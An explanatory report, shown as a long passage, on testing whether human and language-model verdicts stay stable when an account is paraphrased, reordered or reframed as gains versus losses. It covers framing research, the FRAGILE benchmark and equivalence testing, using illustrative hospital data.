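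The noise floor is sometimes zero. In a control for *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models changed none of their verdicts when 100 pairs of answers were repeated unchanged, but each changed 19 to 47 when the answers swapped places. Even with no changes, the repetition is useful because it lets the researchers attribute the flips to order. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) states that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor".

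For people in a between-subject design, the equivalent is an additional group that reads the original. The tester can use a formula to predict how far two random groups will differ by chance, so the additional group mainly checks the procedure. For instance, groups recruited from different mailing lists might disagree by far more than predicted, and without the additional group the tester would blame the wording.

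### The hospital example with data

Suppose 1,000 managers take part in the hospital test, 200 for each text. One additional group reads the original word for word. These numbers are invented.

| Text | Would keep the tool (of 200) | Share | Difference from original | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 130 | 65% | | |
| Same text again | 126 | 63% | −2 points | 4.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 128 | 64% | −1 point | 4.8 points |
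| Reordering | 120 | 60% | −5 points | 4.8 points |
| Loss version | 100 | 50% | −15 points | 4.9 points |

For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people with approval rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the loss version, the standard error of the gap is √(0.65 × 0.35/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200), or about 0.049 (4.9 percentage points). The gap of 15 points is about three times that, which chance would rarely produce. The paraphrase differs from the original by less than the repeated text does. The effect of reordering is unclear, because a gap of 5 points with a standard error of 4.8 is as compatible with no effect as with a true effect of 10 points.

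Subtracting the 2 points found for the repeated text and reporting an effect of 13 would be a mistake. The 2-point difference is one draw from a range of chance differences and has its own standard error of 4.8.

All four differences are negative, partly because they share a reference group that may have approved slightly more often by chance. The tester can reduce the effect of chance by pooling the two groups that read the original, which gives 256 approvals from 400 managers, or 64%. The gaps are then 0 points for the paraphrase, 4 for the reordering and 14 for the loss version, and the standard error of the last gap falls to 4.3 points.

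### How many managers would change their verdict?

Leaving sampling error aside, a 15-point gap means at least 15% of managers would give a different verdict if they read the other version. The true share could be much larger, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) use an example in which 40% of customers share their data when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out. If the default affects everyone in the same direction, it changes the choice of 25% of customers. But some people may be "frame-defiers", whose choices shift in the opposite direction. In the hospital example, a defier might be a manager who takes a frank report of late patients as a sign of honesty and trusts the tool more.

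The table shows two populations that would both produce 65% approval for the original and 50% for the loss version.

| Managers who would | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool after either version | 50% | 15% |
| Drop the tool after either version | 35% | 0% |
| Keep after the original, drop after the loss version | 15% | 50% |
| Drop after the original, keep after the loss version | 0% | 35% |
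| Change their verdict in total | 15% | 85% |

If the approval rates for the two versions are p and q, the share of managers whose verdict would change lies between |p − q| and 1 − |p + q − 1|. These limits follow from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Recruiting more managers doesn't narrow this range, because no manager reads both versions.

A small gap is therefore weak evidence that few people respond to the wording. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the extreme case, in which two designs of a website each have a click rate of 50%. Switching designs might affect nobody, or it might affect everyone, with half of users starting to click and half stopping. The 1-point gap for the paraphrase of the hospital account is compatible with 71% of managers changing their verdict.

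*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) acknowledges that such extremes are improbable, and a tester can often rule them out with information about the evaluators. Suppose half the managers are experienced, and their approval falls from 90% to 70%, while approval among the new managers falls from 40% to 30%. The overall rates are still 65% and 50%. But at most 40% of the experienced managers and 70% of the new ones can have changed their verdicts, so the overall upper limit falls from 85% to 55%. If approval had risen in one group and fallen in the other, with the same overall rates, the lower limit would have been higher.

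The tester can learn more from the data by assuming that no manager is a defier, someone who would keep the tool after reading the loss version but drop it after reading the original. Under that assumption, the 50% who would keep the tool after the loss version would also keep it after the original, and the 35% who would drop it after the original would also drop it after the loss version. The wording therefore sways the remaining 15% of managers, and 59% of the other 85% want to keep the tool.

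### Separating version, evaluator and case

The hospital test covers a single account, but evaluating a summarising system requires many *cases*, each with its own account and versions, and preferably several evaluators. Verdicts will then differ not only because of wording but also because some projects are better than others and some evaluators are harsher. Analysts separate these sources by splitting the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

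In a small invented example, one model rates two accounts, each in two versions, on a ten-point scale. Each rating is averaged over enough runs to remove almost all the effect of chance.

| Case | Gain version | Loss version | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital trial | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| School trial | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

Each case mean is 1 point from the overall mean of 6, so cases contribute 1² = 1 to the variance. Each version mean is 0.5 from the overall mean, so versions contribute 0.5² = 0.25. Adding these effects to the overall mean predicts 7.5 for the hospital's gain version, 0.5 below the actual rating, and the other three predictions are also off by 0.5. These errors contribute another 0.25, called the *interaction*, which arises because wording affects the hospital's ratings but not the school's. The three parts add up to 1.5, the variance of the four ratings.

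Any measure of sensitivity to wording should include the interaction between the wording and the item being rated. If loss wording lowered half the ratings by 2 points and raised the other half by 2, its average effect would be zero, even though it changed every rating.

Now suppose individual runs vary around these averages with a variance of 0.5. The total variance of single ratings is then 2, of which wording accounts for 0.5, or 25%. Without repeated runs, the tester could not tell the interaction from the noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the two by asking each question ten times in one wording and then once in each of 30 wordings at temperature zero. This takes few runs, but given Ayyagari's results, the spread across wordings probably still includes a little noise.

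Gain and loss wording follow the same rule in every case, so a tester can estimate their average effect. Paraphrases follow no shared rule, so the third paraphrase of the hospital account has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of the school account. *Brittlebench* treats its rewritten test items as *nested*, which means that the analysis estimates how much wording matters within each item, not the effect of "paraphrase three" across items.

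Using different evaluators adds further sources of variance. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares scores from seven providers' models. Differences between the texts explain only 34.4% of the variance in scores on average, though they explain 74% for sentiment. The rest arises because some models give higher scores overall than others, and because the gaps between models vary from text to text.

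Rewording may also change different evaluators' verdicts on different items. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged the same items under equivalent wordings of a safety policy. For every pair of models, less than 20% of the items that flipped for either model flipped for both. Lukassen and colleagues seem to find the opposite, with a correlation of 0.95 between typed models and recent language models in the prompts on which they tend to flip.

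The studies used different changes of wording, but their results could also be compatible. Suppose every model has an independent 30% chance of flipping on each of a set of fragile items and never flips on any others. The models have identical tendencies, yet two of them will both flip on only about 18% of the items where at least one does. Repeated runs would show whether models differ in which items they tend to flip on, or whether they flip at random on the same fragile items.

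A tester who knows the components can decide what to collect more of. More runs reduce noise, and more cases improve the estimate of the average effect across accounts. But if one model is unusually sensitive to loss wording, testing it on a thousand more accounts won't show that other evaluators are less sensitive. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the same argument about benchmarks, where more test items can't correct for a model judge that favours one system.

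### Average or largest divergence?

A tester who uses several versions has to reduce the differences between them to one result. In the hospital example, the three rewordings differ from the original by 1, 5 and 15 points, so the tester could report the average difference, 7, or the largest, 15.

The average is suitable for comparing summarising systems, as long as each is tested on the same mix of versions. But it is easy to dilute. If the tester added nine more paraphrases with a gap of 1 point each, the average would fall to 2.5, even though the loss version would affect the verdict as much as before.

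The largest divergence is more useful when somebody might choose the wording to get a particular verdict. It can't fall as the tester adds versions, and it usually rises, partly because a longer search finds more influential wordings and partly by chance. If two groups of 200 managers with a 65% approval rate read the same text, the gap between their approval rates will exceed 3.2 points half the time. With 20 such pairs of groups, the largest gap will exceed 10 points half the time. Ayyagari warns of a similar problem with repeated runs, where the share of cases on which a model ever changes its verdict grows with the number of runs.

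The largest divergence therefore means little unless the number of versions tested is also reported. The tester can estimate its noise floor by giving the identical text to as many groups as there are versions and taking the largest gap among them. Another safeguard, which needs fewer evaluators, is to give the most influential version and the original to new evaluators. The gap will probably be smaller the second time, because that version was selected partly by luck, and the tester should report the new figure.

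## How far do verdicts move under paraphrase, reordering and gain/loss reframing?

Of the three changes, gain/loss reframing has the best-documented effect on people. In choices like the 1981 disease problem, it shifts the share of people who pick an option by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points, about half the shift in the original experiment. The effect of reordering is harder to predict, and there is little direct evidence on how people respond to careful paraphrase. Small language models change many verdicts even under plain paraphrase, so they are a poor guide to how far people's verdicts would move.

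### Choices between a sure result and a gamble

Psychologists usually report the size of a framing effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group. To turn *d* into percentages for a choice between two options, suppose that people's leanings follow a bell curve and that the two wordings pull the groups equally far to either side of an even split. The shares choosing an option are then

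Φ(*d*/2) and 1 − Φ(*d*/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A *d* of 0.20 gives 54% against 46%, and a *d* of 0.60 gives 62% against 38%.

The most trustworthy estimate for the disease problem comes from the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014). Research teams ran the same short experiments in a web browser on 36 samples, totaling 6,344 people. The combined estimate included every sample regardless of its result, so selective publication can't have inflated it. The effect was *d* = 0.60, or a gap of about 24 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981.

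Other estimates for similar problems are close to this. Kühberger and colleagues (1999) pooled more than 40 studies and found that 63% of people chose the sure option when outcomes were framed as gains, against 41% when they were framed as losses, a gap of 22 points. DeKay and colleagues (2022) replaced human lives with money, animals or crops, changed the numbers and probabilities, and still found an average gap of about 26 points.

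A larger meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), suggests that published effects may be too big. It combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average *d* of 0.50 when separate groups read the two versions. But there were suspiciously few small studies with small effects, and a cluster of results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A standard correction, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the results look symmetrical, added 93 studies and lowered *d* to 0.22, or about 9 points.

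That correction probably goes too far for the disease problem. The original problem's uncorrected average *d* in this meta-analysis was about 0.55, slightly less than Many Labs found without selective publication. When Steiger and Kühberger (2018) corrected for publication bias in framing research, their estimate rose to 0.52. The method McDonald and colleagues used can overcorrect if small experiments found larger effects for a reason other than missing studies, such as their choice of scenarios. For moral scenarios that differ more from the disease problem, where the uncorrected average was 0.46, the true effect could still be well below 20 points.

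The choice of evaluators seems to matter less than the choice of text. McDonald and colleagues found a *d* of 0.52 for students and 0.46 for other participants, a difference that chance could easily explain, and almost exactly 0.50 both online and in person. In Many Labs, most of the variation in results came from differences between the 13 effects, and almost none from differences between the 36 samples. A tester with a fixed budget would therefore probably learn more from additional accounts than from recruiting the same number of managers in several ways.

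Framing effects can depend heavily on which outcomes each option states. In the disease problem, the sure option states only half its outcome ("200 people will be saved"), while the gamble states both of its outcomes. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested 81 variants and found that the usual pattern could grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options gave the positive figures, the negative figures or both. Mismatched descriptions don't fully explain the effect, however, because DeKay's 2026 replication, with 1,697 participants, found that it persisted when the descriptions were matched and complete.

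Gain and loss wording may also work by changing what people think about first. According to query theory, people choose by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what the reasons are for and against an option, and the earlier questions bring more reasons to mind. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) compares experiments that left this order alone with ones that manipulated it. The effect of the frame on choice was smaller when the order was manipulated, with a *d* of 0.39 (about 15 points) instead of 0.92 (about 35 points).

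A tester could reduce the divergence in the same way, by asking every manager to list the tool's drawbacks before its benefits. But managers who read a digest at work don't do this, so the test would understate how much the wording affects them.

### Ratings of a single figure

Few AI-written accounts ask the reader to choose between a sure result and a gamble. The managers in the hospital example judge one tool, partly by how many patients staff saw on time. Their task resembles McKenzie and colleagues' ground beef experiment, which described the same meat by its lean or fat content. Psychologists call this *attribute framing* because it changes only how one attribute of one thing is described.

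Food studies suggest that gain wording moves ratings more than intentions. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies, Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues (2021) found an overall *d* of 0.47 in favour of gain wording. The effect was 0.82 for attitudes towards the product but only 0.05 for intentions. *The effect of attribute framing on beliefs and attitudes* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which positively worded information about allergy medicines made people think the medicines more effective, like them more and feel more certain. These effects were also large, for both branded and generic products.

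If the same difference held for AI summaries, a tester who asked managers to rate the tool out of ten could find a large divergence, while one who asked whether they would keep it might find hardly any. But the food results come from different studies with different products, and a shopper's plan to buy yoghurt also depends on its price and taste. Framing does change decisions in medical scenarios, where a systematic review found that people were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival rates instead of death rates. It is safest to ask for the verdict that the account's real readers have to give.

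Gain/loss wording has much less effect in advice. A summary could end by saying that the hospital will cut waiting times if it keeps the tool, or that it will miss the chance to cut them if it drops the tool. In meta-analyses from 2008 and 2009, O'Keefe and Jensen found that this choice changed the persuasiveness of messages by a *d* of only about 0.10. Reframing the reported results is therefore more important than reframing the closing recommendation.

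### Reordering

Order can affect a judgment even if the reader remembers every fact. Hogarth and Einhorn explained why in 1992 with their *belief-adjustment model*, in which a person starts with an opinion and adjusts it as each piece of evidence arrives:

S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k[s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the opinion after the kth piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term s(x_k) is the strength of that evidence, and R is the reference point for judging it. When people ask whether evidence counts for or against a claim, R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 to 1.

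The weight w_k depends on the current opinion, S_{k−1}. It is αS_{k−1} for unfavourable evidence and β(1 − S_{k−1}) for favourable evidence, where α and β measure how sensitive the person is to each kind. Unfavourable evidence therefore lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and favourable evidence raises a low opinion more than a high one.

Suppose a manager starts undecided, at 0.50, and has α = β = 1. She gives the on-time figure a strength of 0.4 and the cost increase a strength of −0.4.

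| Order | Start | After the first fact | After the second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-time figure, then costs | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Costs, then on-time figure | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

In the first order, the good news raises her opinion by 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20, to 0.70. The bad news then lowers it by 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.28, a larger change because the drop is proportional to her current opinion. She ends up at 0.42, leaning against the tool, but she would lean in its favour if she had read the same facts in the opposite order. This stronger influence of later evidence is called *recency*.

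With α = β = 1, the gap between the two final opinions equals the product of the two facts' strengths, here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, whatever her starting opinion. Two opposing facts of strength 0.1 would produce a gap of only 0.01, and two favourable facts would produce no gap. In this model, reordering should matter most for accounts with strong facts on both sides.

Hogarth and Einhorn predict recency for people who revise their opinion after each fact. When people instead give a single verdict at the end, they predict *primacy*, meaning that the first fact has more influence, if the series is short and simple. If the evidence is complex, they expect people to keep adjusting their opinion as they go, which again produces recency. A manager who reads four short sentences and then answers one question should therefore show primacy, while one who works through a long project report could show recency.

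These predictions don't always hold. The shoppers in *First Impressions* gave ratings after each stage, which should favour later information, yet they anchored on the first source they read. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that moving the cost increase to the end will soften it. Testing it in both positions is safer.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from order effects. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. In one pair of scenarios, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, the only way to save them is to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, it is to push someone into the trolley's path. People were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they had considered the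 push first.

The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. The order of the scenarios also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to wait and consider other ways of describing the case before they answered. This did not reduce the effects, and philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were no less susceptible. Philosophers also showed a framing effect on a version of the disease problem.

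These experiments changed the order of whole cases, each with its own judgment. Someone who has just condemned the push may want to be consistent, or may have noticed a similarity between the two acts. Neither applies to a manager who gives one verdict on one account. Many Labs replicated an order effect with the same limitation. In the original study, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters if they had first been asked whether communist countries should admit American ones. The replication asked about North Korea instead. The first question reminds people of fairness, so asking it first does more than change the order.

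There seems to be no pooled estimate of how much verdicts shift when the facts in a short account are reordered. Order effects are well established in general, but without such an estimate, a larger or smaller gap would be as plausible as the 5-point one in the invented hospital data.

### Paraphrase

Survey researchers have the longest experience with rewording. In a split-sample experiment, they give a random half of respondents one wording of a question and the rest another. In a famous example from 1941, Rugg asked Americans about speeches against democracy. Of those asked whether the United States should allow such speeches, 62% said no, but only 46% of those asked whether it should forbid them said yes. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in the Many Labs project, replacing "the United States" with the name of each participating country. The effect was among the largest of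 the 13 they tested and larger than in Rugg's original study, although its size varied from sample to sample.

In the survey, 62% said no to "allow" and 46% said yes to "forbid". A government that doesn't allow something forbids it, so the 16-point gap at first appears to be an effect of paraphrase alone. A tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks can't explain the gap, because it would lower the 62% and raise the 46%, which would narrow the gap.

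However, the two questions may not be equivalent. In the first group, 62% said that speeches should not be allowed, while 54% of the second group did not say that they should be forbidden, so at least 16% of people would presumably have answered both ways. Those answers may be consistent, because "forbid" suggests a new law with penalties, while "not allow" could mean refusing a permit or withholding approval. Someone could dislike such speeches without wanting the police to stop them. A strict certifier should reject the pair, or at least add a sentence to both versions specifying what the government would do.

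Another well-known case has the same problem. Tom Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987) reports that Americans support spending on the poor much more than spending on "welfare". The word "welfare" has unpleasant associations, but it also refers to particular programmes, which a person might think are a bad way to help the poor.

These cases show that a single word can move an answer as much as a switch from gains to losses, but such words tend to change the meaning slightly. They are little evidence about ordinary paraphrases, such as "costs went up by 8%" for "costs rose 8%". Direct evidence on these is scarce, perhaps because few experimenters want to test a rewording they expect to have no effect. If the certifier is strict, ordinary paraphrases probably have only a small effect on people's answers. A large effect would be a good reason to check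 the versions again for a difference in meaning.

### What FRAGILE measures in language models

*Framing Matters*, a preprint from May 2026, introduces FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 scenarios in which a model must choose between two options. The scenarios cover moral dilemmas, emergency medicine, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. The main experiments use three open models from 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters, but the researchers report similar patterns in larger and closed models.

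The researchers first recorded which option the model preferred, then rewrote the text to favour the other one. They did this in three ways:

- Value-laden narration retells the scenario so that it appeals to a value behind the other option, such as care for others or freedom of expression.
- A time-horizon version describes the other option by its short-term consequences and the preferred option by its long-term consequences.
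- A vivid version describes the other option in concrete, active language and leaves the preferred option alone.

They compared these versions with paraphrases that favoured neither side. The table shows how often each model's verdict changed, with the rate for the matching paraphrase in brackets.

| Type of version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
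| Time horizon | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

The abstract gives an average flip rate of 28.6%, but this matches the overall figure for Llama alone. The mean across Llama, Mistral (21.9%) and Qwen (32.3%) is 27.6%. Plain paraphrase also changed between 11% and 23% of verdicts, so much of the flip rate is not specific to framing. Compared with paraphrase, value-laden narration added 15 to 26 percentage points, the time horizon added 7 to 18, and vividness added nothing.

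Value-laden narration also caused large flips more often than paraphrase did. The researchers sampled each model repeatedly and counted flips in which each option's share shifted by at least 15 points. These occurred in 31% to 36% of all cases under value-laden narration, compared with 4% to 18% under paraphrase. Elsewhere the paper gives 21% for Llama under value-laden narration, which would still be well above its 4% under paraphrase.

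A 40% flip rate can reflect the same size of effect as a 20-point gap between groups of people. FRAGILE always frames the case against the model's first choice, so every case can flip. Suppose instead a summariser's wording always favoured option A, and the model would otherwise choose A half the time. Only the other half of the cases could flip towards A, and if 40% of them did, the share choosing A would rise by 20 points. The paraphrases didn't favour either option, so part of the difference between the framing and paraphrase results comes from aiming the framing against the model's first choice.

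### Do FRAGILE's versions keep the facts fixed?

A model judge rated the preservation of facts highly, with averages between 4.44 and 4.96 on the benchmark's five-point scale, but the published examples are less reassuring. In a scenario about "a post with harmful ideology", one value-laden version describes the post as unsafe for people, and another describes it as a contested idea that raises an open debate. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to remove the post, because a contested idea may be harmless.

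The vivid versions can also add facts. In the paper's example, "censor the post" becomes an instruction to hit censor and stop the post from spreading, which adds the claim that censorship will work. If vividness had produced a large effect, this addition could have explained it.

Time-horizon versions can differ in substance as well as wording, because a treatment's effect this week and its effect months from now are separate facts. In an emergency, the near-term effect may properly decide who receives treatment. Llama changed 78.8% of its verdicts under this framing in medical triage, compared with 42.2% under paraphrase. In moral dilemmas it changed only 11.5%, fewer than the 15.5% under paraphrase. If Llama were generally swayed by words like "immediately", the effect should have appeared in both domains. The pattern makes more sense if the model treated the time horizon as information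 about urgency, although the many changes under paraphrase suggest that its triage decisions were also unstable.

FRAGILE's results for value-laden and time-horizon wording are best read as upper limits on the effect of wording alone, because many of the versions resemble emphasis framing, which a frame-invariance test excludes. The benchmark includes no systematic gain/loss reframing and no reordering of facts.

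### Attempts to make the models steadier

The researchers tried several remedies from earlier work, including telling the models to evaluate objectively and asking them to reason before deciding. They conclude that these remedies amplify sensitivity to framing. When the models were told to evaluate objectively, overall flip rates rose to 50.7% for Llama, 52.3% for Mistral and 53.1% for Qwen.

Two unrelated coin tosses disagree half the time, so we would expect a flip rate near 50% if the verdicts on the two texts were unrelated. The instruction produced similar rates for all three kinds of framing, even vividness, which had little effect without it, so it may have made the models' answers erratic in general. The remedies clearly failed to produce stable verdicts, but these flip rates don't show that the remedies made the models more responsive to framing.

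The researchers' own method, VALIGN, intervenes inside the model. A prompt first tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to rely on its core values. The method then alters the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that represents the text partway through processing:

h* = h + αŵ

h′ = h* − Σ(h* · v̂ᵢ)v̂ᵢ

Here h is the original hidden state, and ŵ is a direction extracted while the model answers a question about its own values. Adding a multiple of ŵ moves the state towards those values. Time-horizon and vivid rewordings move the state most along the four directions v̂ᵢ, which the second equation removes.

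Overall flip rates fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. Mistral improved only modestly and still changed 31.5% of its verdicts under value-laden narration. When the researchers left out the removal step (the second equation), Llama's flip rate for time-horizon versions was 45.6%, higher than with no remedy. The value prompt and the added direction alone therefore can't explain Llama's improvement on those versions.

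A model that ignored the scenario would never flip, so fewer flips aren't always better. If time-horizon wording carries real information, removing the model's response to it could make some verdicts worse. VALIGN also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of a commercial service lack. Even where it works, it changes the evaluator, not the account, so a steadier model could pass an account whose wording still affects human readers.

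### Can models stand in for people?

In *WildFrame* (2025, revised in January 2026), Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky took naturally occurring sentences with a clear positive or negative sentiment, reframed them in the opposite direction, and collected sentiment judgments from both people and models. In the 2025 version, which covers 1,000 texts and eight models, every model's framing effects correlated with the human ones at 0.57 or higher. Positive reframing influenced both people and models more than negative reframing did.

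This is encouraging but limited. A correlation of 0.57 means that the human responses account for about a third of the variation in a model's responses. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a model whose responses always shifted twice as far as people's would score 1. The reframings can add facts, such as a clause about losing one's friends in a sentence about winning a prize. And the participants judged the sentiment of a sentence, which is easier to agree on than whether a hospital should keep a tool.

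Other evidence suggests that the hardest transformations for models may not be the hardest for people. Among versions that a strict certifier would accept, gain/loss reframing is probably the hardest for human evaluators. For models, a change of position can be at least as disruptive. The small open models in *Will the Judge Flip?*, for example, changed many of their verdicts when two answers swapped places. People also seem to respond less to time horizons. Across 97 estimates, messages that stressed near rather than distant consequences were only slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.07, though those messages were very different from medical triage.

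If the actual reader is a model, such as an automated reviewer that approves a coding agent's reports, the tester should use that model as the evaluator. If the readers are people, models are more useful for screening, because they can cheaply read hundreds of versions and pick out a few for human evaluators. The tester should add a loss version and a reordering to that selection even if neither changed the models' verdicts, because screening with models alone would miss any wording that sways only people.

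## What counts as passing?

An account passes a frame-invariance test if the verdicts rule out any divergence large enough to matter. The tester has to set this limit, called the *equivalence margin*, beforehand. The tester also needs a rule for combining the results of several versions, and a plan for accounts that don't pass.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

An account should not pass just because its versions show no statistically significant difference. A difference is significant at the usual level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A study with very few participants is unlikely to find a significant difference even when a real one exists, so an account could pass only because the study was small.

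Suppose 13 of 20 managers who read the original hospital account would keep the scheduling tool, compared with 10 of 20 who read the loss version. The approval rates, 65% and 50%, are the same as with 200 managers per version, but with 20 per version the gap would have to reach about 30 percentage points to be significant. If the true gap is 15 points, a study this small will miss it about five times in six.

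Psychologists often make this mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, reports that 108 articles in *Social Psychological and Personality Science* had used the words "no effect" by August 2016. In almost all of them, the claim rested on a nonsignificant result.

Very large studies have the opposite problem, which matters when the evaluators are language models, because extra runs are easy to add. With 20,000 runs per version, a gap between 65% and 64% would be statistically significant, though few people would object to an account because of it.

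### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, so the tester presumes the divergence is too large until the data show otherwise. The method comes from pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs and processes drugs, where researchers sometimes need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

Lakens explains a simple form of it, the *two one-sided tests* procedure. Let Δ be the true gap in approval between the original and a version, and let *m* be the margin. The tester tries to reject two hypotheses:

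Δ ≤ −*m*

Δ ≥ *m*

The version passes if the tester can reject, at the 5% level, both the possibility that the true gap is below the lower limit and the possibility that it is above the upper one. The paraphrase of the hospital account lowered approval by 1 point, with a standard error of 4.8. With a margin of 10 points, that gap is 11 points above the lower limit and 9 points below the upper one, or 2.3 and 1.9 standard errors. Both distances exceed the required 1.645, so the paraphrase passes.

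A 90% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, gives the same answer. The version passes if the whole interval lies between −*m* and *m*. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. A version whose true gap equals the margin will pass no more than about 5% of the time.

Lakens applies the procedure to the claim that exposure to organic food makes people's moral judgments harsher. In a replication with 184 participants, the control group's average judgment was 5.25 on a seven-point scale and the organic food group's was 5.22. The margin was 0.384 points, and both tests were significant. The replication therefore ruled out any effect larger than 0.384 points, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect.

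### The hospital data

The table applies a 10-point margin to the invented hospital data, with 200 managers per text. A positive number means that fewer managers approved of the tool after reading that text than after reading the original.

| Text | Drop in approval | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text again | 2 points | −5.9 to 9.9 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | 1 point | −6.9 to 8.9 | Passes |
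| Reordering | 5 points | −3.0 to 13.0 | Undecided |
| Loss version | 15 points | 7.0 to 23.0 | Does not pass |

The reordering is undecided because its interval includes both zero and gaps of more than 10 points. Testing more managers could resolve this. If the tester had recruited 800 per version and found the same 5-point gap, the interval would run from 1.0 to 9.0 and the reordering would pass, even though the gap would differ significantly from zero. But the tester should fix the number of managers in advance, because recruiting more after each disappointing result gives an unsound account extra chances to pass.

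The loss version does not pass. Its gap clearly differs from zero, but the interval starts at 7.0, below the 10-point margin, so the data don't show that the gap exceeds the margin. Showing that would take just over 500 managers per version if the gap stayed at 15 points. A fair report would state that the wording affected the verdicts and that the effect may or may not be larger than the tester was willing to accept.

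The first row raises a concern about the size of the study, because the managers in that group read exactly the same text as the reference group, yet the text only just passed. If one fewer of them had approved, the upper end of the interval would have been 10.4 and the result would have been undecided.

### How many evaluators are needed?

The *power* of an equivalence test is the chance that a version passes when its true gap is some stated size, usually zero. For a true gap of zero, Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number of people in each group:

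n = 2(z_α + z_β/2)² / d²

Here *d* is the margin divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts with 65% approval, the standard deviation is √(0.65 × 0.35), or about 0.477. A 5% error rate gives z_α = 1.645. Power of 80% leaves a 20% chance of missing a true equivalence. The formula halves that 20% because a random gap in either direction can cause a miss, so z_β/2 = 1.282.

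A 10-point margin then requires about 390 evaluators per version. A 5-point margin requires about 1,560, because halving the margin quadruples the number needed. With the 200 managers per version in the example, even a perfect rewording would pass a 10-point test only a little over a third of the time.

These numbers apply only if rewording has no effect. If the true gap is 3 points, which is well inside a 10-point margin, reaching 80% power takes about 585 evaluators per version.

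A tester who worries about only one direction needs fewer. For example, a hospital regulator may only want to know whether the original gets more approval than the loss version, not whether it gets less. The regulator can drop one of the two tests, which reduces the number needed for a 10-point margin from 390 to about 280.

Recruiting this many hospital managers would be expensive, and there may not be enough of them. Language models can supply thousands of verdicts, but a pass based on repeated runs of one model would apply only to that model.

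### Choosing the margin

Nobody appears to have proposed a standard margin for frame-invariance, and the 10 points used here are arbitrary. In drug development, regulations often set the margin, for instance by treating differences of up to 20% as clinically unimportant. Someone testing an AI summary has to justify the margin another way.

The best basis for setting the margin is the cost of a wrong decision, when somebody can estimate it. Suppose 300 hospitals will decide about the tool after reading the account. A 10-point gap in approval rates would then mean a net change of about 30 decisions. If a wrong decision costs a hospital £20,000 and the supplier of the account will accept total losses of at most £300,000, the supplier can tolerate 15 changed decisions, which implies a margin of 5 points. This calculation may understate the harm, because changes in opposite directions cancel out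 in the approval rates. It may also overstate the harm, because neither decision is wrong for managers whose values leave the question open.

For ratings, the tester can look for the smallest difference that matters to the person giving them. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. The smallest important difference is 9 millimetres, because that is where patients report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal". Similarly, a tester could ask managers for a rating out of ten as well as a decision, and find out how far the rating has to fall before they start to drop the tool.

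Another possible basis is the noise floor. If an automated reviewer changes 4% of its verdicts when it rereads the identical text, a company that already accepts this inconsistency might let rewording change up to another 4%. But this approach gives erratic evaluators wider margins. Among the four models Ayyagari tested, the least stable would get a margin about 75 times as wide as the most stable. Random flips also tend to cancel out over many accounts, whereas a summariser that always reports gains pushes every verdict in the same direction.

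Chance differences between groups of people can't serve as the noise floor here because they get larger when the tester recruits fewer people. A smaller study would therefore justify a wider margin.

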